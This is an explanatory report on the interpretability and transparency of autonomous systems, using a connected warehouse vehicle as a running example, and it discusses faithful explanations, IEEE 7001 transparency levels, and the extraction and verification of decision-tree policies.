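# Interpretability of autonomous systems: how agent decisions are explained and what the explanations assure

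## Autonomous systems, connected devices and the case for transparency

An autonomous system senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots, industrial controllers and software agents. Many of them choose actions using a model trained on data, usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numerical weights why a vehicle braked at one crossing but not the next.

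Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an autonomous system arrives at its actions. Transparency is broader and means that people who need information about a system's workings, records and limits can get it. Those who ask for either usually want assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Some engineering reviews recommend interpretability alongside closer integration with the Internet of Things (IoT), the networks of sensors, controllers and actuators that exchange data and commands. These recommendations are related because every added connection gives an explanation more to cover.

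### Sensing, deciding, acting

An autonomous system works in a loop. A model estimates the situation from sensor readings, a decision rule picks an action, and actuators (motors, valves, locks) carry it out. The action changes the surroundings, which the sensors then read again. Georgiades (2026), in *IoXT*, gives the example of software that picks a fan speed from a temperature reading, after which the fan alters the temperature that the sensor reads next. A wrong choice of fan speed therefore affects the controller's next input, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph does not change the next photograph.

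The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a sequence of actions from feedback. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines them as follows. A state is a set of features, such as position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, that describes the situation at one moment. An action is one of the moves open to the agent. The reward is a number that scores the immediate outcome of an action in a state, and the agent tries to maximize the return, which is the total reward it collects over time. The policy, π, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. The value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

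An agent with good Q values can act simply by picking the action with the highest one. In Q-learning, a common way of getting such values, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{best}})$$

Here Q_old and Q_new are the estimated values of the action the agent has just taken, before and after the correction. The reward it has just received is r, and Q_best is the highest value among the actions available in the state it has reached. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Agents often get only partial information about the state, which Saulières calls an observation. When there are too many states to tabulate, a neural network approximates Q or the policy, which makes the agent's decisions opaque.

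A driverless vehicle carrying pallets through a warehouse may approach a crossing between two aisles where shelving blocks part of its camera's view. A sensor above the crossing covers the hidden part and sends its readings to a gateway, a small computer that passes data between devices. The gateway relays the message "crossing clear" to the vehicle, which must continue or stop.

Invented numbers show how much that message can matter. Suppose a clean pass earns a reward of 1, a collision −100 and a stop 0, and the episode then ends. If the crossing is clear with probability p, then Q(continue) = p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. If the camera alone supports a p of 0.95, continuing is worth about −4 and the vehicle should stop. If the relayed message raises p to 0.995, continuing is worth about +0.5 and the vehicle should go. The message changes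 the decision, although the camera supplied most of the evidence. A trained network may not compute this sum explicitly. Its weights produce the choice, so a supervisor who asks why the vehicle went can't find the reason in a line of code.

### What a connection adds

The Internet of Things (IoT) has no sharp boundary, as Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They offer a workable test: every IoT device can sense or change something in the physical world. Thermometers and cameras sense, while door locks and robotic arms act. According to a NIST discussion draft, connected systems may also act on their data "with or without human intervention". IoT and autonomy overlap only partly, since a networked thermometer makes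 no decisions and a robot can be autonomous without a network.

Autonomous systems and connected devices increasingly overlap. *Securing the future* (2025), a review of security for connected devices, divides their history into three generations. In the first, sensors collected data passively and people made every decision. Devices in the second made limited decisions but relied on central infrastructure. The current generation learns, predicts and acts with minimal human input. It includes drones that inspect a crop and start spraying it, and self-driving vehicles that exchange data with roadside equipment. The warehouse vehicle also belongs to this generation.

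The most obvious change for that vehicle is that part of its input now comes from elsewhere. Georgiades notes that the network can lose, delay, duplicate or reorder packets, and that a gateway can filter values, convert their units or merge several readings into one. Two inputs with nearly the same value can therefore differ considerably in reliability. For example, the vehicle's policy may not distinguish a "crossing clear" reading that left the sensor a twentieth of a second ago from one that sat in a buffer for three seconds.

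Connected actuators can also be operated remotely. In slides on the draft of the Boeckl report, NIST identifies remote access to physical systems that people could previously access only on site. The network that carries messages to the vehicle may also carry commands to it, or to a fire door two aisles away.

Boeckl and colleagues note that manufacturers and other third parties may keep remote access to a device, or control over it, after an organisation has installed it. In the warehouse, one company might supply the crossing sensor, another the gateway and a third the vehicle, and each might keep its own records or none. The software in these parts also changes on different schedules. *Securing the future* points out that in decentralised systems nobody manages firmware updates from one place, and that some devices are offline when an update goes out. The parts may then run in a combination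 that no one has tested. NIST (2026) has since revised its security guidance for manufacturers to cover the full IoT product and include more on what they tell customers about maintenance, support and end-of-life. That should help a warehouse operator know what it has bought, but it does not let the operator reconstruct what the equipment did.

The operator needs records for that, but they are often sparse. NIST warned in another draft passage that IoT systems may be unable to log their operations and that administrators may have "little or no visibility" into a system's current state and composition.

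### Where the pairing with interpretability comes from

In a short review, *The Evolution of AI in Autonomous Systems*, Taha, Alkayyali and colleagues (2024) write that future directions include "advancements in AI interpretability and integration with IoT technologies". This recommendation appears in the results section, and the paper describes a method with case studies and expert interviews, but no case, interview or measurement supports it. Earlier, the paper gives one reason for each direction, and neither reason connects interpretability to IoT. IoT is expected to make systems more capable by providing more data, while research on interpretability and better decision frameworks is meant to address ethical concerns.

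Taha and colleagues drop IoT in their conclusion. They still say future research should improve interpretability, now alongside quantum computing and a wider range of applications, but they apply the word "prioritize" to adaptability and robustness. The paper is a list of promising topics, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that interpretability ranks first, or anywhere in particular.

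Surveys of explainable AI (XAI), methods meant to make a model's decisions understandable to people, give fuller reasons. In an early one, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things*, Kök, Okay and colleagues (2023) argue that connected devices often act autonomously and in real time, in complex and changing surroundings, so people struggle to understand the reasoning behind a decision and need a way to check it. Their argument does bear on safety, but it has a gap, because no one checks a real-time decision before it takes effect. The explanation comes afterwards, so it can make the system safer only through what somebody does next, such as repairing the device, retraining the model or narrowing its permitted uses.

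Kök and colleagues then list eight further reasons with little argument. These include data collection, predictive maintenance and intelligent automation, which are mostly things AI can do with sensor data whether or not anyone explains the result. Their paper also offers little evidence to support claims about autonomous machines. Of the 45 papers they selected, they assign 13 to security and privacy and only two to autonomous systems and robotics, although their text describes four. Page limits shaped the selection, so the count is a poor measure of the size of the field.

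Fault-finding is the best-argued reason for transparency in this literature. *Explainable AI in IoT* (2025) gives the example of a model that shuts down a conveyor belt because it suspects a fault. The engineers cannot fix the root cause unless they know which sensor readings triggered the shutdown. The example works because it identifies a person, a task and the information that person lacks. The same survey describes a method for diagnosing low-cost sensors, for instance by flagging temperature errors caused by humidity. The method still has difficulty distinguishing a broken sensor from unusual surroundings, a distinction that would matter to a maintenance crew.

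On accountability, Karras, Giannaros and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems*, come closest to giving a reason for treating interpretability and connection together. They argue that interconnection makes a system more complex, and that a distributed, autonomous system makes it harder to establish where data came from and who is responsible for an outcome. They present XAI as the answer, but their own review gives grounds for caution. They searched work from 2018 to 2025, mainly on smart cities and agriculture, and found that only a minority of studies address causal attribution where there are many sensors, although accountability would depend most on being able to trace an outcome to its cause in such systems.

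Almost all of the literature cites user acceptance as a reason for transparency, but it is the reason with the least argument behind it. *Digital Privacy in IoT* (2026) is typical. In one paragraph, it credits explainability with trust, accountability, the discovery of biases and errors, and regulatory compliance, and its only illustrations are smart-home assistants and healthcare monitoring. Kök and colleagues do cite an experiment with a simulated human–robot team in which explanations improved task performance as well as trust. The distinction between performance and trust matters because an explanation that raises trust in a bad system makes matters worse. If a warehouse crew stops watching the crossing because the vehicle's display always gives a plausible reason for its actions, the crew has accepted the vehicle without gaining any assurance about it.

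*Explainable AI in IoT* warns that explainability alone does not guarantee responsible AI and that a poor explanation can give users a false sense of security. In its example, a chart attributes a security alert to "network traffic volume", which sounds informative but tells an analyst almost nothing about which packets or protocols were at fault. Transparency can also help attackers. The survey reports work in which they used explanations to disguise malicious traffic from a detection model.

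### The argument at its strongest

The surveys contain the material for a better argument than most of them make. The argument is that if an agent's policy is opaque, connecting the agent to other devices makes the opacity worse, because a single decision can affect more and its causes are harder to find.

Connecting vehicles widens the harm that one fault can cause. A vehicle with no network can hit only what is in front of it. When forty vehicles run the same policy and take messages from the same gateway, a weakness in how the policy treats stale messages affects every crossing at once. If the vehicles also share their estimates, one vehicle's mistaken "clear" becomes evidence for another.

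If the vehicle went through the crossing and struck a trolley, the camera may have missed the trolley, the overhead sensor may have misread the floor, the gateway may have delivered an old reading, or an update may have changed the meaning of "clear" (for example, from no object in the crossing to no person). Or every input may have been correct, and the policy gave too little weight to a grey shape at the edge of the image. Most of these causes are impossible in an unconnected vehicle, and the rest lie inside one machine from one maker. Georgiades concludes that if nobody recorded which sensor produced a value, which step altered it or which version of the model used it, no explanation method can restore those links with certainty after the accident. Nor can an investigator assume that a model retrained since the accident explains what the old one did.

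An opaque decision can do more harm in a connected system, and people are less able to learn from it when it does. That is a good reason to make these systems understandable before they are deployed.

The argument is still open to the objection that connection also brings safety benefits. The overhead sensor covers floor that the camera cannot, and Boeckl and colleagues list remote monitoring and troubleshooting among the uses of networked equipment. Whether a given connection raises or lowers the overall risk depends on the installation.

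A more awkward objection is that good records would be enough to check most of the candidate causes in the trolley case, without anyone understanding the policy. If the gateway held a message for three seconds, a pair of timestamps would show it. Only the last possibility, that the policy gave too little weight to the grey shape, requires someone to understand the network. The argument therefore supports transparency in the broad sense more firmly than interpretability in the narrow one. It also leaves the ranking open, because a fixed rule that stops the vehicle whenever a message is more than a fifth of a second old might prevent more collisions than any explanation. Such a rule would fit Taha and colleagues' emphasis on robustness.

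The argument establishes a need, but the separate claim that explanations meet that need rests on four premises that the surveys mostly leave unstated.

Premise 1 (match): The explanation matches what actually produced the action.

Premise 2 (use): Someone can use the explanation to predict what the system will do, or to catch its errors.

Premise 3 (chain): The explanation covers the whole path from sensor to actuator.

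Premise 4 (carry-over): What the explanation showed under test still holds in deployment.

Conclusion: The explanation gives assurance that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold, so each needs its own evidence. Match fails if the vehicle's display highlights the empty floor in the camera image when the relayed message tipped the decision, as in the sum above. Use fails if the account is correct but lists several hundred weighted features for a shift supervisor who has two seconds to press a stop button. An account such as "the vehicle continued because it received a clear message" may be correct and easy to act on, but it fails on chain because it omits the three seconds that the message spent in the gateway.

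Carry-over is the easiest to overlook, because the explanation may have been correct when it was made. Engineers might establish during trials, with fresh messages and good lighting, that the vehicle gives sensible weights to the camera and the message. Then the warehouse adds taller shelving and the gateway's supplier ships an update. Nobody yet knows whether the finding from the trials still holds after these changes.

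How many of the premises a person needs depends on what the explanation is for. The engineer with the stopped conveyor belt wants to know about one past event and can manage without carry-over. A manager deciding whether to let forty vehicles run overnight with nobody on the floor needs all four premises.

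## What interpretability means for a system that acts

All four premises are claims about an explanation, and researchers disagree about what an explanation is. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. He advised researchers to define the term before claiming that a model is interpretable. His definitions mainly concern models that make predictions, so they need some adapting to apply to a vehicle that acts.

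### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Lipton separates how a model works from what else people can learn from it. Three properties concern how it works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer) tests whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, people can prove that training will settle on a single solution, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

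In post-hoc explanation, a separate method takes the trained model and produces a sentence, a highlighted image or a set of similar past cases, often without revealing how the model computes its output. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this way, since the process they use to explain a decision may differ from the one they used to make it.

Lipton calls his three properties "transparency", but standards use that word for the supply of information to people. This report uses it in that wider sense and counts his three properties as forms of interpretability. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a definition of interpretability close to the one used so far, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An explanation is one way to reach that understanding, and reading a short rule is another. Miller also distinguishes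 explanation from justification, which argues that a decision was good and need not describe how the system reached it. For example, "Stopping was the safest option" justifies a stop even if the real cause was a lost packet.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) tries to merge the competing definitions into one set. It defines an explanation as information that helps a representative member of some target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. A system is explainable if it has a means of producing such information about itself or another system, and self-explainable if it explains itself. In the paper's example of one system explaining another, a smart coffee machine fails to fill an order, and a phone app later tells the customer that the machine was being cleaned. In the warehouse, one company's dashboard might likewise explain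 another company's vehicle, using only what the vehicle transmits.

Leue and colleagues then tighten the definition so that information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably improves understanding. That would suit a certifier, but it is very demanding. They call an explanation correct if it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and they concede that a completely correct model of the surroundings is a problem. A learned policy adds another difficulty because its weights describe it exactly, but nobody can easily deduce a reason from them. They support the definition with a comparison of earlier definitions and two invented traffic scenarios, so it remains a proposal and not yet settled usage.

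They also use "post-hoc" for an explanation that comes after the event. Lipton and Saulières use it for an explanation that a separate method produces after training, which is the sense used here. A method that explains a trained network's choice as the vehicle brakes is therefore post-hoc in the second sense but not the first.

### Why this rather than that?

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The finding he stresses most is that people ask contrastive questions. Someone who asks "Why did the vehicle stop?" usually wants to know why it stopped rather than continued. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and what the person expected the "foil".

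Whether an answer is useful depends on the foil. As *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates, "because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. If a supervisor expected the vehicle to carry on, "there was a pallet in the way" is a good answer. If she expected it to steer round the pallet, the same answer doesn't help her, because the pallet was a reason either to stop or to steer round it.

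Contrasts can also make explanations shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. The program can explain why it labelled one a beetle rather than a spider by citing the animal's six legs, without mentioning eyes or wings. That would not explain why it chose beetle over bee, because bees also have six legs.

Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's view that older theories of explanation can handle contrasts without a special theory. Miller himself cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions have no hidden foil and call for an unbroken chain of causes. Whoever is right, both kinds of explanation seem useful for autonomous systems. A supervisor who asks why this vehicle stopped while the one behind it went, or why it stopped at noon but not at nine, wants the difference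 between two cases, while an accident investigator often wants the whole chain.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be short and answer the right question but still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The first premise, match, requires faithfulness.

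They imagine a system that explains its decisions about a text by highlighting words. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the first kind of highlight and reject the second, but every highlight misrepresents what influenced the model. The use premise therefore holds, while the match premise fails. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know when to distrust the output, but studying the highlighted words would not help an engineer repair the model.

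People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so a test has to compare the explanation with what the model does. They apply this requirement even to models built to be readable, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify.

An explanation can describe the camera image accurately and still name the wrong cause of the agent's decision, so an accurate explanation is not necessarily faithful. The correctness that Leue and colleagues require would need to cover causes as well as facts.

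Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks or regions of input. In the warehouse, a method could be faithful in open aisles but poor at half-hidden crossings. An average over both would still be high, because vehicles spend most of their time in open aisles.

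### What action adds

To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "trolley", it is often enough to consider the photograph and the model. The reasons for an action may lie in the future. Suppose a vehicle can take a long aisle, which costs it 1 immediately and earns 10 three steps later, or a short aisle, which costs nothing but ends in a queue and earns only 5 three steps later. With a discount γ of 0.9 per step, the values are:

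$$Q(\text{long}) = -1 + 0.9^3 \times 10 \approx 6.3 \qquad Q(\text{short}) = 0.9^3 \times 5 \approx 3.6$$

The vehicle should take the long aisle because of a queue that is not in the current camera image. Highlighting part of that image would therefore not explain the choice.

The value of an action also depends on what the agent will do afterwards. If engineers add an inspection stop at the end of the long aisle and the later reward falls from 10 to 3, the long aisle is worth only about 1.2. An agent that has learned the new values will then take the short aisle. Nothing at the junction has changed, so an explanation that covers only the junction would miss the reason for the new behaviour.

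Partial understanding of a system is less useful than it seems when the system makes a long sequence of decisions. If a supervisor can predict 99% of a vehicle's individual decisions and her mistakes are independent, she has about a 13% chance of predicting 200 in a row. Each action also changes what the vehicle senses next, so after her first mistake, she bases her later predictions on the wrong position.

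Saulières sorts explanations by which of three things they explain. The first is the whole policy, such as how the vehicle generally behaves at crossings. The second is a particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its surroundings, such as how the vehicle ended up in a closed aisle between 14:02 and 14:05. The third is a single action in a given situation, such as why the vehicle continued at that moment. The field has no agreed taxonomy, and this one is his own, drawn from more than 250 papers. It is useful because explaining one of these well doesn't guarantee explaining the others well. For example, each of a vehicle's actions can look sensible on its own even when together they make it circle the same shelf repeatedly.

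Saulières also notes that counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change in the input for the agent to act differently, are rare in reinforcement learning. If Miller is right about how people ask questions, the field has neglected one of the more natural ways to answer them.

### Who needs to understand what

The right target for an explanation depends on who is asking. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems in which people and machines work together, groups people by role and expertise. End users without specialist knowledge need simple accounts, while skilled operators such as pilots need detailed information specific to their field. Developers and technicians need to understand the model itself to debug and change it. Regulators and insurers look for compliance and dependability.

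In the warehouse, a worker on foot mostly wants to know whether the vehicle will stop for her. A remote operator who can take over needs to know within seconds why it is hesitating. The maintenance engineer has more time but must find the component or training data at fault. A regulator cares less about any single stop than about the vehicle's policy as a whole and how the company tested it.

Kong and colleagues have no separate category for accident investigators, who need to reconstruct a sequence of events afterwards, perhaps without the manufacturer's help. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, gives investigators a prominent place. It also includes bystanders, safety certifiers, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The draft sets no levels of transparency for engineers, because it treats designers and developers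 as the people who apply the standard.

### Transparency as a testable requirement

The draft standard, since published as IEEE 7001-2021, defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability is the part of transparency accessible to non-experts.

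Each of the five groups has its own scale from 0 to 5. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
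| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the simulation without the manual. An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property for each level. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that companies can use the standard to assess an existing system or to specify one before they build it. In an invented example, Winfield and colleagues specify a hospital cleaning robot at level 3 for investigators and justify leaving out level 4 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn,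 a justification that would not apply to the warehouse vehicle.

The standard defines transparency specifically enough for a buyer to ask for it. Compliance is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A vehicle with a decent manual and no log would qualify. Winfield and colleagues themselves say that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and they want companies to report the level for each group.

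The higher levels also depend on the explanations being faithful. An assessor can easily see that a "why" function exists, but it is harder to check that its answers are honest, as the definition requires. The working group discussed a related concern that an explanation generated by the system could introduce errors that a plain log would not. For a neural network, the "reasons" in a level 4 log might themselves be post-hoc explanations, so an investigator would do well to trust the level 2 timestamps first.

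Logging standards have lagged too. In 2021 there was no general logging standard for robots that level 3 could refer to, although one existed for cars. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) mentions a draft specification for an "Ethical Black Box" for social robots.

A more recent technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, describes methods for making AI systems explainable and advises on which ones suit which stakeholders' objectives over a system's life. The stakeholders include developers, auditors and system integrators. Integrators are a welcome addition because they connect the crossing sensor, the gateway and the vehicle. A company can use the specification to choose methods, whereas IEEE 7001 contains requirements that an assessor can check.

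### Four hard cases

Suppose a vehicle's policy is a decision tree with readable tests and 50,000 leaves, each specifying an action. If the tree is balanced, one decision takes about 16 tests, which a technician can check in a minute. The whole tree contains 49,999 tests. Reading one per second would take almost 14 hours, and the reader would remember very little. A single action is therefore interpretable, but the policy as a whole barely is. Lipton suggested that simulatability might refer either to the size of a model or to the work needed for one output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. Even the 16 tests help only if they mean something, and a test such as "Is image feature 212 above 0.4?"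 explains nothing even though it is easy to read.

Suppose the manufacturer publishes its entire network, with the code and the training data. Outsiders can now run their own tests and reproduce any decision, but they still cannot say why the network made it. The company has been transparent in the wide sense, but the network is no more interpretable than before. The term "algorithmic transparency" is little help because its definitions conflict. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to models whose calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny, which would seem to include the published network, while Lipton's version concerns training and excludes it. The IEEE working group asked whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part but not understand the resulting behaviour, and Winfield and colleagues list this among the problems they faced. The draft definition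 suggests that the answer depends on the reader, since a file of weights means nothing to a warehouse worker but may be useful to a certifier with the tools to test it.

A third vehicle displays the sentence "I am choosing the safest way forward" whenever it turns, stops or speeds up. The sentence might be true, but it applies equally to the fact and the foil, so it does not explain why the vehicle stopped rather than continued. In Miller's terms it is a justification. A careful assessor would not award level 3 for end users just because the vehicle has a "why" function, since the sentence contains no information about causes.

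The last system is a gate at the crossing with a simple controller. It closes the gate if the overhead sensor reports an object or if the latest message is more than a fifth of a second old. Anyone can simulate this rule. Suppose the gate closes on a worker's arm and nobody logged the sensor readings. From the rule, an investigator can tell that the cause was a reported object or a stale message, but not which. She knows the policy π and the action a, but not the state s, and more than one state leads to the same action. The controller is fully interpretable, but nobody can fully explain why it closed the gate. A level 2 log would have shown which condition closed it, though not whether the sensor's report of an object was correct.

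## Reading the policy itself, as a decision tree or inside the network

Anyone can read the gate controller's rule because an engineer wrote it down. A trained network contains no such rule, so researchers have tried two approaches. One is to put the policy into a form that people can read, such as a decision tree, a set of rules, an equation or a short program. The other is to leave the network as it is and work out what its internal values represent. Both bear directly on the match premise because they deal with the procedure that produces an action.

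### Policies in a readable form

In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 54 in which an agent learns a readable policy from the start and another 34 in which researchers train a surrogate, a readable model that imitates an opaque one. The figure of 54 is a little generous because it includes 20 papers on hierarchical policies, only 12 of which focus on interpretability. In a hierarchical policy, a high-level policy picks sub-tasks and low-level policies carry them out. An observer who knows that a vehicle is on the sub-task "cross the aisle" still doesn't know how it determines that the aisle is clear.

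Decision trees are the most common surrogates, partly because good trees are hard to learn directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an earlier method that trains a tree without a network to imitate. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, it scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. Their own method, VIPER, starts from a trained network and reached 200. It works as follows:

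1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there.
3. Draw a training set from all the states recorded so far, favouring those where a wrong action would cost most.
4. Fit a decision tree to that training set.
5. Run the new tree, record the states it visits and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Step 5 is needed because the tree makes mistakes the network doesn't, and these mistakes lead it to states the network never visits. A tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of what to do in those states.

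The weight in step 3 is the difference between what the network expects to earn and what it would earn after the worst available action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the return from state s if the network follows its own policy. In the earlier sums for the warehouse crossing, stopping was worth 0 and a collision −100, so the weight is 100 if a trolley certainly blocks the crossing. If the crossing is 99.5% likely to be clear, continuing is worth about 0.5 and stopping 0, so the weight is about 0.5. VIPER is therefore about 200 times as likely to draw a given record of the blocked crossing as one of the clear crossing. But these weights depend on the network's own estimates, so a danger the network underestimates will get too little weight in the tree's training.

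Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an invented example. One policy copies the expert in every state except the one where the expert turns towards the reward, so it earns nothing. Another disagrees with the expert in every state but one and earns almost the full reward by a different route. A high rate of agreement with the expert therefore doesn't guarantee a high reward. The example also shows a risk in using a surrogate as an explanation, since a tree that scores as well as the network may make quite different decisions.

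The trees did score well:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of the video game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The only loss is about 4%, on the half-cheetah. The drawback is the size of some trees, shown in the second column. An engineer can take in 3 nodes at a glance and 31 with some patience, but not 9,757. Weighting does keep the trees smaller. On Atari Pong, an older imitation method without it needed 7,967 nodes to match VIPER's 769-node tree.

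*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents at once, which would suit a fleet of vehicles better than a single-agent tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for growing large trees without regard to interpretability. This is the 50,000-leaf problem again, and it suggests that the better reason to have such a tree is that a computer can check it.

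### Proving something about a tree

Suppose the warehouse vehicle runs the following decision tree. It stops if the distance sensor reads under 3 m. Otherwise, it continues if the crossing is reported clear and stops if it is not. The manufacturer wants to prove that the vehicle never continues when the sensor reads under 3 m.

Only one of the tree's three leaves is "continue", and a case can reach it only by failing the test r < 3, where r is the reading in metres. This proves that the tree never outputs "continue" for a reading under 3 m. For a tree with thousands of leaves, a program can collect the tests on the path to each "continue" leaf and check whether they allow a reading under 3 m, so nobody needs to understand the whole tree.

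The proof is about the sensor reading, r, but the manufacturer cares about the true distance, d. If the sensor's error never exceeds e, a decision to continue guarantees only that d ≥ 3 − e. With an error of up to 0.2 m, the obstacle could be 2.8 m away, and engineers could restore the margin by raising the threshold to 3.2 m. Raising the threshold would not help if the sensor missed a trolley and reported 10 m of empty floor. The second test has a similar weakness, because a "clear" message passes it even after a three-second delay in the gateway. The tree fully satisfies the match premise and the proof is sound, but neither fact supports the chain premise.

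The proof also doesn't show that the vehicle will stop in time. A vehicle travelling at 3 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop. To prove that the vehicle never hits anything, the manufacturer would also need a model of how it moves.

Bastani and colleagues had such a model for toy Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the paddle never misses. The ball's motion and the tree can both be written as linear formulas that apply in different regions. The researchers combined these into one formula that is true only if the paddle misses, and gave it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds for every starting position in the model, including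 those nobody tested.

The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs, adding a node at the top of the tree to override the bad action and making the paddle slightly longer. With either one, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The proof applied only to the repaired tree, not to the original network. The network did not miss from that starting position, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it would miss from another.

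They could prove less about the other tasks. For cart-pole, the guarantee that the pole stays up covers ten time steps and relies on a linear approximation of the physics. They had no model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, they measured how far the inputs could change at five random states before the tree chose a different action. Each measurement took under three seconds. A verification tool for neural networks, run on a separately trained network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

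All of these trees had meaningful inputs. The Atari tree received the position and speed of the ball as numbers, while the network it imitated worked from the screen image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes that recent readable policies for games often assume that a deep-learning system has already picked out the objects in an image. The warehouse vehicle would need something similar to turn a camera image into "obstacle at 3.4 m", and a proof about the tree would not cover that opaque step.

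### Deploying the tree or consulting it

The best-known case for readable models is a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She concluded that people should use models they can read when the stakes are high. She also argued that the difference in performance between readable and opaque models is often insignificant when the data are structured and the features are meaningful.

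VIPER's results fit Rudin's reply quite well, because its trees lost no performance on three tasks with a handful of meaningful inputs. They also fit the objection, because the half-cheetah tree lost some performance even when it was too large for anyone to read. A camera image is also very unlike structured data with meaningful features. Rudin's case is strong for the gate, which needs two readings and a threshold, but much weaker for the part of the vehicle that recognizes a grey shape as a trolley.

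How much the objection matters depends on how the tree is used. If the manufacturer deploys it, the tree is the policy, so explanations read from it are faithful by construction, proofs about it apply to the vehicle, and any loss of performance affects the vehicle. If the network still controls the vehicle and the manufacturer uses the tree only to explain its actions, performance doesn't suffer, but the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong. A tree that agrees with the network on 99% of decisions would give the wrong action about 100 times in a shift of 10,000 decisions. Those errors could easily cluster at half-hidden crossings, where the network is hardest to imitate and where investigators need explanations. Even when the tree and the network choose the same action, they may reach it in different ways.

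A middle course is to let the network drive but allow the vehicle to continue only when the tree also outputs "continue". The proof then covers the vehicle, because the vehicle never continues on a reading under 3 m, whatever the network does. The drawback is that the vehicle stops unnecessarily whenever the tree is too cautious. This gives some assurance without making the network any more interpretable. The supervisor can see why the tree overruled the network, but still can't see why the network stopped the vehicle by itself.

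### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

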